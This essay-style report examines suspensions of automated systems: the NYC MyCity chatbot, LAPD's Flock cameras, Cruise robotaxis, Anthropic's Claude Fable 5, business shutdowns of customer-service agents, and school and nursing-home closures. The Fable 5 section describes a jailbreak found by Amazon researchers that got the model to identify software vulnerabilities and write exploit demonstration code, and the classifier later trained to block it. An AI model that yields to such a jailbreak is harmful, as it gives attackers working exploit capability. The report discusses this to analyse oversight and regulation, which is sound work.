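The agency and the auditors also disagreed about what users thought. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Of those, 50 were negative, which is 71% of the people who gave an opinion, or about 2% of all questions. Neither figure is an error rate, because users who said nothing may have been unhappy or may not have noticed a mistake, and annoyed users are probably more likely to click. The auditors' tests are better evidence of a fault, because identical questions sometimes got different answers and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result.

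If the pass mark had been 95%, the chatbot would have passed by the agency's figures and failed by the auditors'. The city seems to have had no pass mark, so the dispute over the figures had no consequence. The auditors recommended a review of whether to continue, change or end the whole MyCity project. The agency rejected this recommendation and the auditors' six others, and the chatbot stayed online. In Ontario, doctors were likewise already using the AI scribes that the province's auditor criticised.

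Zohran Mamdani became mayor on January 1, 2026. Four weeks later, while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city had taken it down by February 4.

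Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of $12 billion, so the saving alone hardly explains the decision. Mamdani could also end the chatbot without admitting a mistake of his own. Adams had promised New Yorkers the best chatbot system in the world, which made it harder for him to withdraw it. A withdrawal after a change of mayor is what one would expect if people are reluctant to withdraw systems they chose, but a single case can't prove that an independent decision-maker would have acted sooner.

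Replacing the chatbot was easy because the city's website already contained the information. The closing notice, quoted in VICE's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot*, said that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to NYC.gov. It did not mention wrong answers, so an employer who had followed the chatbot's advice and kept workers' tips would not have learned from the notice that this was illegal.

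### Los Angeles police and Flock

Flock Safety sells cameras that read the number plates of passing cars so police can find vehicles listed as stolen or wanted. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used 138 of them, along with readers from Motorola and Axon. On July 10, 2026, the inspector general of the Police Commission, the department's civilian oversight board, published an audit of all three companies' readers. The LAPD stopped using Flock a day later, and some journalists concluded that false alerts were the reason.

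#### What the 32.3% is a share of

Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* reported that the audit found a 32.3% error rate for Flock's cameras. But the audit, *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, gives no such rate, and the alerts used to calculate it came from Axon's cameras inside police cars. In August and September 2025, 337 of these alerts led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle. In another 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched but later found that the vehicle was not stolen. The 32.3% figure is evidently those 161 cases as a share of the two groups combined (498).

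| What 161 is divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| 498 alerts that ended in a recovery or a finding that the vehicle was not stolen | 32.3% |
| 5,911 different number plates that set off an alert | 2.7% |
| 50,183 alerts, including repeated alerts for the same plate | 0.3% |

None of these is a reliable error rate. Axon's software recorded "no action taken" whenever an officer did not select an outcome, and 4,575 alerts carried that label. If 5% of those alerts, or 229, led to investigations that nobody recorded, the 32.3% figure could be anywhere from about 22%, if all 229 vehicles were stolen, to about 54%, if none were. The inspector general warned that the data was not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

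The cameras had read the plates correctly in all 161 cases, so more accurate cameras would not have prevented the errors. The inspector general blamed inaccurate or outdated records, such as entries for cars that police had already recovered. Entries from the county sheriff's department do not expire automatically. Staff might have prevented some of the errors by rechecking old entries.

The errors can still be dangerous, because officers who believe a car is stolen may call for backup, draw their weapons and order the driver out. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD renegotiating deal with Flock Safety to access company’s license plate readers* (2026) notes that not all of the 161 cases led to police intervention, so the number of innocent drivers stopped is unknown.

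#### Why the police stopped using Flock

When the LAPD suspended its use of Flock surveillance cameras, its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, cited "serious concerns around civil liberties and civil rights issues" (Rogelberg, 2026, *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers*). Critics had accused Flock of letting federal immigration authorities use data from local police. The main disagreement was over who owned the data and what happened to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD suspends use of Flock surveillance cameras over privacy issues* (2026). The department's three-year agreement with Flock was already due to expire that day, although the inspector general gives the expiry date as June, and city lawyers had been working on a new contract.

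The audit probably added to the pressure for the decision, although 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* suggests that it was the direct cause. What the audit revealed about the contracts probably mattered more than the 161 alerts. The inspector general found that the 2023 agreement let Flock use its data for any purpose. The department also had no written agreement to protect the Axon data that officers searched through Flock's software. California's state auditor had recommended better safeguards in such contracts in 2020.

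The Los Angeles Police Department ended its agreement with Flock because of privacy concerns, and the agreement's expiry date gave it a convenient moment to act. It kept using Axon's and Motorola's cameras because their contracts protected data better, according to CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras*. False alerts don't explain the decision, since they came from Axon's cameras.

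The stop was closer to a suspension than a withdrawal. By July 14 the department was negotiating a new contract that would give it ownership of all the data and forbid Flock from sharing it or training AI on it. Flock's cameras kept recording, and a new contract could give investigators access to the stored images. That day the Police Commission also backed a halt to new cameras and contracts until the public had been consulted, according to KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026). The inspector general wanted better records of police stops that result from alerts, which would help the next auditor calculate a real error rate.

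### Cruise's driverless taxis

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate cars with nobody at the wheel. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging when they first met after the crash. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

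Neither ground was a low score. Cruise had calculated earlier that year that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers would have had over its first million driverless miles. Those were the company's own figures, but the cars might have passed even on an accurate average in the month of the crash. A knock-out criterion would have helped only if somebody had thought to forbid driving with a person under the car. A scorecard therefore can't replace a general power to stop an agent after an incident that nobody foresaw. The second ground is easier to specify in advance, and the benefits office did so by making a false report from the provider a reason for withdrawal.

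The DMV had already tried a milder measure. In August 2023, after a robotaxi collided with a fire engine, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Even in October, the DMV left Cruise one permit, for testing cars with a safety driver.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States. It recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned in November. The suspension was costly for Cruise, which laid off about 24% of its workforce in December 2023. When General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits in California. Passengers in San Francisco could take an ordinary taxi or a robotaxi from Cruise's competitor Waymo, so the DMV could suspend Cruise without risking a queue like the one at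 the benefits office. Nobody can know how many crashes the suspension prevented, because Cruise's cars might have improved if they had kept driving.

California has since added smaller sanctions, which fits the theory of responsive regulation. Under rules the DMV first proposed in April 2025, it can limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather instead of suspending the whole permit. These limits resemble the narrower tasks the benefits office can assign its agent. Since July 2026, a separate state law has let police send the company a notice when one of its driverless cars appears to break a traffic rule. The notices give the DMV a source of information about mistakes other than the company, which it lacked after the Cruise crash.

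### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

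The government used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. It cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned more about the reason, which involved a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) found by researchers at Amazon. The jailbreak made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

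Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence. The government may also have worried less about the vulnerabilities in the report than about what else the technique might unlock.

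Officials lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and users regained access on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique. The company says the classifier succeeds more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

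The classifier may not have been the only reason for the return. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to future models and to assign its own staff and computing power to joint research. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Bove also describes earlier conflicts between the company and the administration, including over military uses of its models. Because the government published no conditions for ending the suspension, outsiders can't tell whether the repair or the promises mattered more.

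An official who believed that Fable 5 would help criminals attack hospitals could not reasonably wait six weeks for a hearing. But the government could have given Anthropic the evidence in writing and said what it had to fix. The government could also have first asked Anthropic to block the cybersecurity tasks it was worried about. Instead, every customer lost the model, including those who used it for unrelated work. The disruption was probably smaller than it would have been a year later, because customers had only three days to build services on Fable 5 before losing it and could still use Anthropic's other models.

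Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A published scale would make decisions more predictable, but the companies that sell the models should not be the only ones to decide what counts as severe.

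### Sinch's survey of customer service agents

Companies report switching off agents much more often than governments do. In 2026 Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers at large companies in ten countries. According to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, 74% said they had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that dealt with customers. Among companies that described their governance as fully mature, 81% said so. The leading reasons were exposure of customers' data (31%), invented answers or damage to the brand (22%), and being unable to work out what had gone wrong (16%).

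Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, argues that the more advanced companies notice failures sooner, rather than failing more often. This is plausible. The housing agent's serious errors stayed hidden for two quarters because nobody audited them, and an office that never checked would have had no reason to suspend the agent.

The gap could also exist because companies with mature governance have more agents. If each agent has a chance *r* of being shut down, and the chances are independent, the share of companies with *n* agents that have shut down at least one is

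*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

With *r* at 24%, this gives about 75% for companies with five agents and 81% for companies with six. One extra agent per company could therefore account for nearly all of the difference, even if both groups monitored their agents equally well. Companies that started earlier would also have had more time for something to go wrong.

The order of events may be the reverse of what Morris assumes. A company whose agent exposed customers' data might hire auditors and write rules in response, then describe its governance as mature. Some companies may also trust their controls so much that they give agents riskier work, in which case a higher rate would reflect more failures.

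The answers are hard to compare. The 74% who reported stopping an agent could include both a company that restored the previous version for an afternoon and one that closed its agent permanently. Only about two-thirds of respondents had agents in use, so some of the 74% must have shut down their only agent or counted pilots.

To test Morris's explanation, Sinch would need to count shutdowns per agent per month and measure how long each fault lasted and how many customers it affected. If better monitoring is the cause, mature companies should stop faulty agents sooner and after less harm. Sinch also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells communications infrastructure, which Morris argues should provide many of the safety systems that companies now build for themselves.

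Most of these companies do not seem to regard a shutdown as a disaster, since 98% of respondents were increasing their investment in AI. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, told CX Dive that he sees the high shutdown rate almost as a positive sign, because companies want to get their agents right. Regulators should therefore be careful about judging a company by its number of shutdowns, because counting each one against the company would give managers a reason to leave a doubtful agent running.

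### Closing schools and nursing homes

Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, offer better evidence about a fixed pass mark than any of the AI cases. Ohio law requires charter schools to close if they repeatedly miss a performance standard. *Charter school closure and student achievement* (Deven Carlson and Stéphane Lavertu, 2016) compared schools just below the standard with schools just above it. Students whose schools had to close eventually gained about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in reading and mathematics, a large effect for an education policy. The effect of closure depends on where students go next. *Lights Off* (2017), by Stanford University's CREDO research centre, examined closures in 26 states and found that a little under half of the displaced students moved to better schools. Those students tended to do better than similar students whose weak schools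 stayed open, while those who moved to an equally weak or worse school tended to do worse. Closure was also uncommon, affecting 5.5% of low-performing charter schools and 3.2% of low-performing district-run schools.

The US government can stop Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, from paying a nursing home that fails inspections. It must do so if the home does not meet federal requirements within six months, but a home can avoid this by correcting its faults temporarily. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 63 homes with serious problems and found that 27 had moved in and out of compliance more than once. Officials rarely end payments, partly because residents would have to move. In April 2022 they did so at Laguna Honda, a public nursing home in San Francisco with about 700 residents, and ordered it to transfer or discharge them. The home had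 moved 57 people by the time officials paused the transfers in July, and at least 12 of them died. Some might have died anyway because they were very ill, but the deaths made it hard to argue that the sanction was protecting residents. Laguna Honda stayed open, and Medicare certified it again in 2024.
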